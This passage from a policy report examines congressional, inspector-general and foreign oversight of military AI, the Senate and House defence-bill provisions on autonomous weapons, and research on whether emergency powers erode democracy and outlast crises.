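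A third provision set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating a committee of senior officials to plan for much more capable AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The law did not require anyone to tell Congress when the committee was created, and at the end of June there was still no public sign that it existed.

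Individual members of Congress have little leverage when the Defense Department ignores them. Senator Gallego's June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the autonomous weapons directive was still unanswered about a week later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A committee can do more. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found many provisions in the Senate's latest defence bill that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These restrictions are a small penalty, but they take effect without a court case.

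### The Senate's rules for military AI

The same bill, for fiscal year 2027, contains the most detailed limits on military AI that either chamber has drafted this year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished it on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The AI text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. As Liang describes it, the text would require or forbid the following:

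- Human judgment. Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders must keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force.
- Shut-off. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control.
- Records. Systems must keep the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- Incidents. The Pentagon must keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
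- Nuclear weapons. No AI may take the decision to launch or detonate one.

The records and the repository would probably add the most. If a drone attacked a school bus because its software mistook the bus for a military truck, investigators could find out what the software had detected. Other units with the same drone could learn of the mistake before repeating it. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing, according to NOTUS.

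The bill's human judgment standard is less of an advance because it comes from the Pentagon's existing directive. The shut-off and supervision requirements make the standard somewhat more specific, but the bill still does not specify how much a person must know or decide before an attack.

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to pick targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. A president could therefore make the final decision personally from a list of targets drawn up by AI.

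Press accounts differ on how far the bill restricts domestic surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS describes a ban on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals", which sounds narrower. Liang adds that other Democratic proposals were more specific on this point. An agency's lawyers would look for permissive readings of any vague wording.

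The bill also does not address the directive's waiver. Basumallik and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Deputy Secretary of Defense could still waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon once the law required that review. Congress could settle this in one sentence, by keeping the waiver with a time limit or by abolishing it.

Some stricter ideas came from a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon's test director to certify any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision before troops receive it. Operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability "without fear of reprisal" and would keep training in manual methods so they could carry on when a system failed.

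The committee still supports military AI. In its text, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists a plan to deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed".

### The House's thinner version

The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The department would write the details itself, but the new policy would have to preserve commanders' responsibility and include a way to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force.

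The House committee wanted to go further than the directive by extending the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The directive's senior review does not cover software that suggests targets for a person to strike. Much of the AI in current wars is used for planning and targeting. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

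A fair argument for the House's lighter approach is that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months, as Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statute, but it has little bearing on the nuclear ban, which does not depend on how good the models are.

Basumallik and colleagues suggested that Congress could set detailed rules to expire after one or two years, which would force legislators to revisit them. That would work if Congress passed its defence bills on time. If legislators were deadlocked when the rules expired, the safeguards would lapse without a vote to remove them.

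### Where the bill stands after the elections

The war in Iran, not AI, deadlocked legislators for much of 2026. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the committee's bill on 14 July, when the vote to proceed was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version of the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that House leaders also arranged to attach that version to a disputed bill on voter identification, which made agreement with the Senate harder.

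In September POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, expected negotiators from both chambers to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text, even though the full Senate had never debated the committee's text. The AI rules were still undecided on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include them. As of early December, the chambers do not appear to have published an agreed text. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and the committees would have to start again.

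Democrats won control of both chambers in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the Department of War plans operations with AI, what limits it follows and how its dealings with AI developers affect what it buys. WilmerHale advises companies facing such investigations, so it has a commercial reason to expect many of them. Still, committee chairs control hearings and subpoenas, and those chairs will now come from the party of Gallego, whose letter went unanswered.

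The new majority will find it easier to obtain information than to change the rules, because President Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. The defence bill is the most promising route to changing them because he needs it too.

### Inspectors whom the president can dismiss

An inspector general audits a department from the inside and investigates complaints about it. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand most of the department's records but can only recommend changes. The defence secretary may stop an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security, but Congress must then be told.

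On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled the dismissals unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

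The inspector general offices survived with most of their auditors, but the harm is harder to measure. An inspector general considering an audit of the Pentagon's targeting software now knows that an unwelcome report could get them fired, and that a court may rule the firing illegal without reversing it.

In an earlier audit of military AI, in 2020, the inspector general found that parts of the department and its contractors did not consistently protect the data in their AI projects. The finding was useful because an enemy who can alter training data can corrupt a model. But the audit covered security and management, and did not establish how often any system made mistakes.

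Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose staff the president cannot quickly remove. The office reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's first inventory of AI projects had at least 685 entries but left out classified work. A congressional watchdog also wrote the October 2026 report on Pentagon projects that departed from the department's AI guidelines. Outside auditors can therefore still examine military AI, but they too can only recommend changes, so their effect depends on whether a committee pursues the findings.

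Auditors also rely on staff who are willing to talk. The Senate committee wants the same congressional office to study the Pentagon's whistleblower protections and its use of nondisclosure agreements. This could matter as much as any new audit power, because the engineers who train a model usually learn of its faults first.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency with five seats, reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its members can read classified files. The board cannot halt a programme, but it can publish reports, as it did on mass surveillance in 2014. In July 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism.

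In late January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One seat was already vacant, so only one Republican member remained, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Its staff can finish work in progress, and in May 2025 they published a report on facial recognition at airports.

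Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, reasoning that a board meant to criticise the executive cannot do so if the president can dismiss its members at will. An appeal court suspended his order in July. The government's best argument was that the law gives members six-year terms but does not require a president to have a reason for removing them. Congress could have included that requirement, although the Supreme Court has grown more sceptical of limits on the president's power of dismissal.

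The board's work is hard to replace because it had access to the agencies' files, was independent of the agencies and published regularly. Civil liberties officers inside the agencies can see the same files, but they answer to the agencies' heads. Congressional committees are independent, but they have little time and do most of their intelligence work in secret.

### The Pentagon's own testers

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the body best placed to find a technical fault. Congress created it in 1983 because the armed services were judging their own weapons too generously. It checks whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, with ordinary troops and an enemy who fights back. A major weapons programme cannot move into full production until the director has reported to Congress on the tests, so the office can delay a bad weapon.

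This check works less well for AI. A missile is tested and then built in large numbers to one design, whereas a model may change every few months. The Pentagon also buys much of its software on commercial terms, with no comparable production decision. The U.S. Senate (2026) text of the Coons bill deals with part of the problem by requiring routine tests "across their entire life cycles". Testers would then have more work, because each update would need testing.

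In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Each armed service has its own test agency, so there may have been some duplication, but the office exists to correct the conflict of interest that arises when a service tests weapons it wants.

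The Senate bill would also make the office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work against "adaptive adversaries". If Congress passes both this duty and the proposed budget, the testers will probably have to choose between testing a few systems thoroughly and testing many briefly.

The public cannot judge how the Pentagon's reviews are going. In March 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. DefenseScoop found that after the 2023 revision, officials no longer disclosed whether any weapon had needed one. One official said the new process had begun but that details were "not unclassified".

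Naming a weapon under review could let an enemy start preparing against it, but a yearly total of weapons reviewed would reveal much less. If the total were still zero, the public would know that the exemptions cover nearly everything the military fields. A total of 30, with four refusals, would be evidence that the review has some effect. Congress receives yearly reports on approvals, so its committees could press for the totals to be published.

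### Dutch and British bodies that can refuse

The American bodies mostly advise, but in the Netherlands an independent review board, the TIB, can stop an intelligence operation from starting if it finds the minister's permission unlawful. The board reviews permissions for intrusive methods such as hacking and bulk interception, and most of its members must have been judges. A second body, the CTIVD, inspects what the intelligence services do afterwards and handles complaints.

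The CTIVD's complaints division can also issue binding orders, while an American inspector general can only make recommendations. In June 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the division ordered the two Dutch services to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. The datasets covered millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to the services.

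In a 2022 report, the CTIVD also examined automated tools that search and combine large amounts of openly available data. It found that the Dutch intelligence law offered too few safeguards for them. Legislators had imagined an officer looking things up, but the tools could assemble a detailed picture of someone's life within moments. American law has a similar gap, but no US overseer has comparable powers to act on it.

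The Dutch intelligence services complained that prior approval slowed their work against foreign hackers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks from before an operation to during it. In return, the CTIVD gained the power to stop those operations while they are under way, and the services can appeal to a court.

Britain has a similar arrangement under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister's warrant for interception or hacking normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves it. In an urgent case the minister can act first, but a commissioner must decide within three working days, and the warrant ends if the commissioner refuses. The judicial commissioners work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors visit the agencies. In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner described the way MI5,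 the domestic security service, had been holding some data as "undoubtedly unlawful", and MI5 had to change its systems to satisfy him.

British approval covers data and purposes more than software. Once an agency may lawfully search a dataset for terrorists, it generally does not need a new warrant to use a new model for that search. A 2024 amendment made it easier for agencies to keep datasets where people have little expectation of privacy, partly so that they could train AI on them. A commissioner can approve a whole category of such data instead of each dataset.

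The Dutch and British oversight bodies supervise intelligence gathering, not weapons, and their members are mainly lawyers, so they would not catch a drone that mistakes a bus for a truck. They do show that secret work can be done under an outside veto, because agencies in both countries have operated under one for years, including during the war in Ukraine.

### Does national security lower the bar for safety?

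Even a strong inspector needs a standard to inspect against. Before approving a design, engineers in safety-critical industries set a risk threshold, the highest chance of serious harm they will accept. For example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of national security is eroding such thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern thresholds back to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. AI has no agreed equivalent, and they write that AI companies and some safety organisations have instead proposed looser standards of their own, citing an arms race with China and speculative future dangers. They call this "safety revisionism", in which words such as "safety" are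 still used but no longer refer to a demonstrated failure rate. As a result, military systems could use AI that would not pass the tests those systems traditionally had to meet.

The Pentagon's January strategy, which came out nine months later and put speed first, fits this argument well. Basumallik and colleagues contrast it with section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. This still doesn't set a threshold, but it at least requires an analysis that someone can check.

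Defenders of the military reply that its rules can be stricter than civilian ones. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by severity and likelihood and requires the most rigorous checks for software that controls a dangerous function by itself. The higher the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. Commanders, unlike managers of civilian AI systems, can also be court-martialed. Soldiers have an interest in weapons that work, and Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields.

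Khlaaf and Myers West want the traditional defence standards applied to AI, and the military's defenders say that they are, so the dispute is about whether the military follows those standards in practice. The little public evidence on this leans towards the critics. The watchdog's October finding suggests that projects do not always follow the rules, and the cuts to the test office make it less likely that anyone will notice when they don't.

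Command responsibility is also a weaker substitute for testing than its supporters suggest. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is legally correct, but an operator cannot correct an error the screen doesn't show. Early in the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. The chain of command did not catch the mistake. It is not publicly established that AI caused it, and even a perfectly tested model would have repeated it if given the same data.

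The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism without revealing how any weapon works if it published the failure rate it accepts for each class of system and how many systems exceeded it. Civilian regulators publish their thresholds before a manufacturer applies for approval, which makes it harder to relax those thresholds for a product that somebody badly wants.

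## What studies of emergency powers have found

Most AI safeguards are too new for anyone to have measured whether they are restored after an emergency. Older emergency powers have a longer record, which political scientists and economists have used to study whether emergencies damage democracy, whether governments use the extra powers as intended, and whether they give them up afterwards.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

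In a state of emergency, a government formally declares a crisis and gains powers it normally lacks, such as ruling by decree or suspending some rights. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if four in every hundred democracies normally began to decline in a given year, seven in every hundred would do so under a state of emergency.

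To identify declines, the researchers used data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which combines the assessments of more than 3,000 country experts. In a 2019 Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, the same two researchers counted 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown in V-Dem's data over about 40 years. Democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of the cases where a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency.

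The size of the effect is uncertain. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), the first edition of the same paper, put the increase at 59%. There are so few declines to study that modest changes in the data or the model can change the estimate substantially.

It is also hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline or result from it. The researchers controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality, but these don't measure a leader's intentions. A president who already plans to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as a convenient way to do it. Turkey's president gained decree powers after a failed coup in 2016, and his government then dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs. The coup attempt, the president's aims and the decree powers all made such a crackdown more likely, and a statistical model cannot easily separate their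 effects. The first edition compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. The evidence that emergencies are a symptom of democratic decline is stronger than the evidence that they worsen it.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test because politicians don't cause them. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, covers nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021. It concludes that repeated disasters can cause democratic backsliding, mainly through emergency measures that are hard to reverse. But disasters also make people poorer and angrier, which could harm democracy even without emergency powers. Other researchers have found no damage to democracy from emergencies that governments declared after disasters.

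Emergency powers may not be the main way that crises weaken democracies. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* compares three ways terrorism could do so, and tentatively puts more weight on the growth of the state's security apparatus and on populist politics than on emergency powers. If that is right, ending a legal power on a fixed date would not be enough, because the staff, databases and software would remain.

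### Which powers governments gain

About 90% of the world's constitutions have emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared them in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *State of Emergency*. They scored 351 current and former constitutions on six equally weighted components, each scaled from 0 to 1. A higher score means more power for the executive.

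| Component | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Declaration | The government can declare an emergency itself |
| Approval | Nobody else has to approve it |
| Conditions | Vague grounds such as "general danger" are enough |
| Parliament | The government can dissolve it during the emergency |
| Rights | The government can suspend all of them |
| Media and property | The government can censor the press and seize property without due compensation |

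The first three components measure how easily a government can get emergency powers, and the other three measure what it gains. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so a democratic constitution does not necessarily grant weaker emergency powers.

Constitutions increasingly allow emergencies to be declared over national disasters. Among those with emergency provisions, the share listing this ground rose from 7% in 1950 to 38% in 2017. The share of constitutions that set a time limit and require the legislature to approve an extension also rose, from 19% in 1979 to 36% in 2017, but nearly two-thirds still lacked that protection. The post *Permanent Emergency* blames this kind of gap for emergencies that never end, arguing that constitutions give far more attention to how an emergency starts than to how it must end. The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons also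 has no time limit.

### Do governments use easier powers more?

In earlier work, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies when their constitutions make it easier to do so. The pandemic let them test this on many countries at once, because 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020.

In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency during this epidemic if doing so gave them greater powers. How easily they could declare one made no clear difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their results show that governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose.

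Some governments did not need to declare an emergency because they could already rule by decree. Among democracies with weak decree powers, 79% declared an emergency, compared with 41% to 60% of those with strong decree powers, depending on how much a declaration would have added to their power. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a similar pattern in India before the pandemic, where a long series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

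Other ways of avoiding AI safeguards can similarly take the place of waivers. An agency that writes its own AI rules, or that the law already exempts, has little reason to ask for a waiver. A low number of waivers could therefore mean that officials respect the safeguards or that few safeguards apply to them.

### Do governments abuse them?

In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 to find out whether emergency powers save lives. After allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers.

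A country one standard deviation (0.183) more permissive on the powers half of the index would have about 16% more deaths. This follows from the estimated coefficient of 0.807 on the natural logarithm of deaths, since e^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect.

Bjørnskov and Voigt favor the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. Abuse of emergency powers should do most of its harm when a government invokes them, yet the link was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. Countries with permissive constitutions may handle disasters badly for other reasons. The paper also reports that making emergencies easier to declare damages basic human rights, but the estimates behind that claim are not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is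 that the extra powers did not visibly save lives.

The evidence on terrorism has a similar weakness. In another study, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that repression and further terrorist attacks were more common under states of emergency. But governments probably declare emergencies when they expect more attacks, so the declarations may not have caused the attacks.

During the pandemic, governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than those that had not. But among autocracies, 52% of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with few.

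Most governments follow the formal rules when they declare an emergency, at least on paper. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations and classes 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often, as did governments that needed a second chamber of parliament to approve the emergency. The second finding arises partly because an extra step adds a rule that can be broken, but a demanding procedure may also tempt officials to go around it. Requiring six signatures on a waiver for an AI system could create the same temptation if the unit that wants the system can relabel it as exempt.

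There is also a case for having emergency rules. Countries whose constitutions lack emergency provisions declare emergencies more often, usually under ordinary statutes. Voigt argues in *Contracting for Catastrophe* that rules agreed in advance can protect a country from the urge to "do something" after an attack or disaster. By the same reasoning, a law with a narrow waiver may hold up better than one with no waiver, because officials in a real emergency have a lawful way to act.

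### What breaking the rules bought during the pandemic

V-Dem researchers asked whether governments that broke democratic standards kept more people alive. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020. Only 14 had no violations. The most common kinds were these:

- restrictions on the media (90 countries with major violations)
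- emergency measures without an end date (51)
- official disinformation about the virus (39)
- serious limits on the legislature's ability to hold the government to account (29)
- discriminatory measures (24)

Edgell and colleagues scored each country from 0 to 1 on the extent and severity of its violations, then compared the scores with reported Covid-19 deaths. They controlled for factors including health spending, the age of the population and the level of democracy before the pandemic. They found no significant relationship between violations and either reported deaths or excess mortality, which compares all deaths with the number in a normal year.

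The researchers counted lockdowns and school closures as violations only if they were indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. The result therefore suggests that governments gained nothing measurable by also dropping the end date, sidelining parliament or silencing reporters. It does not show that the emergency measures themselves were useless. Edgell and colleagues acknowledged that the finding is tentative, because the data cover less than a year and a null result does not prove there was no effect.

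Official figures can also make governments that control information look better than they are. *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* reports that autocracies appear to have lower Covid-19 mortality in official counts, but liberal democracies do better on excess mortality. An agency that reports the error rate of its own secret AI system has a similar temptation to understate it, and outsiders have no equivalent of excess mortality to check the figure against.

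### Do crisis powers stick?

The economist Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how American government grew through the world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, court rulings become precedents, and the public gets used to a larger state. Governments also put old laws to new uses. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime to close the country's banks in 1933.

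In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet theory, which holds that powers adopted in a crisis outlast it. They argued that nobody had identified a mechanism that makes these powers permanent, since the legislators and judges who accept a power in wartime can withdraw it in peacetime. They also argued that if every crisis permanently reduced freedom, Americans would have fewer civil liberties than a century ago, but Americans have more. They added that a lasting power is not necessarily bad, because a government can learn from a crisis that its old rules were wrong.

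Their point about learning is good, but Higgs did offer mechanisms, and the long-run growth of civil liberties does not refute him. Liberties could have grown for other reasons, such as social movements and court rulings, and still be more limited than they would have been without the crises.

An invented example shows what evidence would settle the matter. Suppose an army may use AI without prior testing for 10 kinds of task. In a war the number rises to 30, and five years after the war it is 18. Posner and Vermeule could point to the 12 exemptions that ended, and Higgs to the eight that remained. To choose between them, a researcher would need to know two more things:

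- How many exemptions there would have been without the war. Similar armies that stayed at peace could provide an estimate. If theirs also rose to 18, there was no ratchet.
- Why the eight survived. If officials reviewed them and found that untested systems had worked safely, the army learned something. If nobody reviewed them, inertia is the likelier explanation.

Expiry dates could help answer the second question. If powers that stay in force until repealed survive more often than similar powers that expire unless renewed, the difference is due to inertia rather than merit.

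The existing evidence partly supports each side. Governments' behaviour during the pandemic favours Posner and Vermeule, because it improved after the first months. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a V-Dem policy brief by Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), found that violations tended to come early and then declined. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that the number of countries with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later.

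The legal authority for emergency powers has lasted longer. Only 17 countries have ever removed emergency provisions from their constitutions, and all but Austria have brought them back. In December 2020, 43 countries still had pandemic measures without a time limit. A government can stop using a power but keep it available for the next crisis, so the two sides may be describing different things.

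### Half a century of the National Emergencies Act

The United States has tried to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they kept about 470 statutory provisions available to the president. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it and requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end it.

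The limits in the National Emergencies Act have not worked as intended. When President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019, presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the act, and 31 were still in force. By the end of 2024 the total had passed 70, with more than 40 in force, and Trump declared several more in 2025. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year. For more than four decades, Congress ignored its duty to consider a vote every six months on ending each emergency.

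These numbers overstate the tendency of emergency powers to persist, because most of the emergencies support economic sanctions against foreign governments, companies or groups. A 1977 law lets the president freeze foreign assets only during a declared emergency, so ending the emergency would generally end the sanctions. Many of the long emergencies are therefore tools of foreign policy. Others have ended on time. The swine flu emergency of October 2009, for instance, lapsed after a year because nobody renewed it.

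Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which requires a majority in both chambers but does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled out this kind of resolution in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case that began when the House of Representatives voted to reverse immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

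In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives can keep an emergency going even if all the others vote to end it.

In February 2019 the House voted to end President Trump's border emergency, and the Senate agreed in March. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short of the required two-thirds. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the Senate's vote would have ended the emergency. Instead it lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021. The only joint resolution to end an emergency so far is the one Biden signed in 2023, which ended the pandemic emergency.

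The annual expiry date is also a weak limit, because the person who holds the powers decides whether to renew the emergency. The one-year waivers under Biden's framework for AI in national security had the same flaw, since officials could keep renewing them.

The American rule lets a minority prolong an emergency. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the reverse, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator". The legislature would have to vote to continue an emergency, and the majority required would grow each time, so a smaller and smaller minority could end it.

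### What carries over to AI safeguards

None of these studies measured technical safety. V-Dem's experts rate elections, courts and the press, so their ratings would not show whether an army had stopped testing its drone software. The 75% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that a waived test is never reinstated. V-Dem also rates each country's own democracy, so harm to civilians abroad, who may be the main victims of a faulty targeting system, would barely affect the ratings.

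The disaster findings do not apply well to AI exemptions either. They concern broad powers such as suspending rights and censoring the press, while an AI waiver may remove only one test for one system. Many AI exemptions also were not created in response to an emergency. The EU AI Act has excluded defence from the start, so there is no earlier period of full safeguards to compare it with.

Findings about procedures and incentives are more likely to apply to AI exemptions, because they do not depend on what the power is for. An official who can renew a waiver alone is in much the same position as a president who can renew an emergency alone. Findings on substitution should apply too, since any official who faces a demanding procedure will look for an easier one.

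The pandemic results probably apply to some AI safeguards more than others. An end date, a log or a report to legislators takes little time, so dropping it is unlikely to make an emergency response much faster. But testing can cause real delay, and Edgell and colleagues' findings are not evidence that an army under attack could wait six weeks for test results without harm.

Technical safeguards may also recover more easily than political ones. A government that has silenced its critics benefits from keeping them silent, whereas military commanders need weapons that work and so have a reason to resume testing once they have time. Commanders have less reason to resume checks that mainly protect outsiders, such as tests for bias.

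Researchers could study AI waivers directly if they knew when each one began and ended, what it lifted and what went wrong while it was in effect. The public summaries of civilian waivers and the Pentagon's notices to Congress would provide some of this information. But the Pentagon's notices need not cover extensions, so they could show how often officials waive the senior review of autonomous weapons without showing how long the waivers last.

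## Four emergencies and what happened to the powers afterwards

Comparisons of many countries rarely show why one emergency power ends and another survives. These four cases give more detail: American surveillance after September 2001, French policing after the Paris attacks of 2015, phone tracking in Singapore and Israel during the pandemic, and Canada's response to blockades in 2022. They are not a random sample, and most of the powers concern surveillance and policing, not AI testing.

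### The United States after September 2001

Before 2001, American agencies needed an order from a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to tap a phone inside the country for foreign intelligence. They had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or someone working for one. Congress created this system in 1978 after a Senate committee found that officials had long spied on Americans because of their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

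After the attacks, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) bypass the court, whose procedures his administration considered too burdensome. The agency intercepted messages between the United States and suspected terrorists abroad, and collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Bush had to reauthorise the programme every 30 to 45 days, and did so for years. Hardly anyone outside the government could object, because the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed part of it in 2005.

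The bulk collection of phone records then moved to a new legal basis, section 215 of the Patriot Act. Before 2001, the court could order only four types of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental firms, to hand over records, and only records about a suspected foreign agent. Section 215, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks, extended this to "any tangible things" and no longer required suspicion of a particular person (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). In May 2006 the court let the government use section 215 to collect nearly all the call records of certain phone companies.

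The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start from one suspicious number and retrieve its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, then the contacts of that third group. If every phone had 40 contacts, a single search could reach 65,640 numbers.

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme's existence in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which now lacks a quorum, examined it. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records also gave investigators leads on known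 suspects, but these leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

The programme lasted for years without proven value. The board concluded that section 215 did not authorise it, although two of the board's five members disagreed. The board saw no evidence of bad faith, and the rule-breaking it knew of was mostly unintentional.

In June 2015 Congress let section 215 lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. The government then had to name a specific person, account or device, and could follow phone contacts for two steps instead of three. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of call records because phone companies had sent it data it was not entitled to. Section 215 expired in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The law then returned to its October 2001 wording, except for investigations and offences that began before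 the expiry.

The interception of messages survived in another form. Section 702, the 2008 law at issue in *Clapper*, lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The secret court approves general procedures once a year but not individual targets. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

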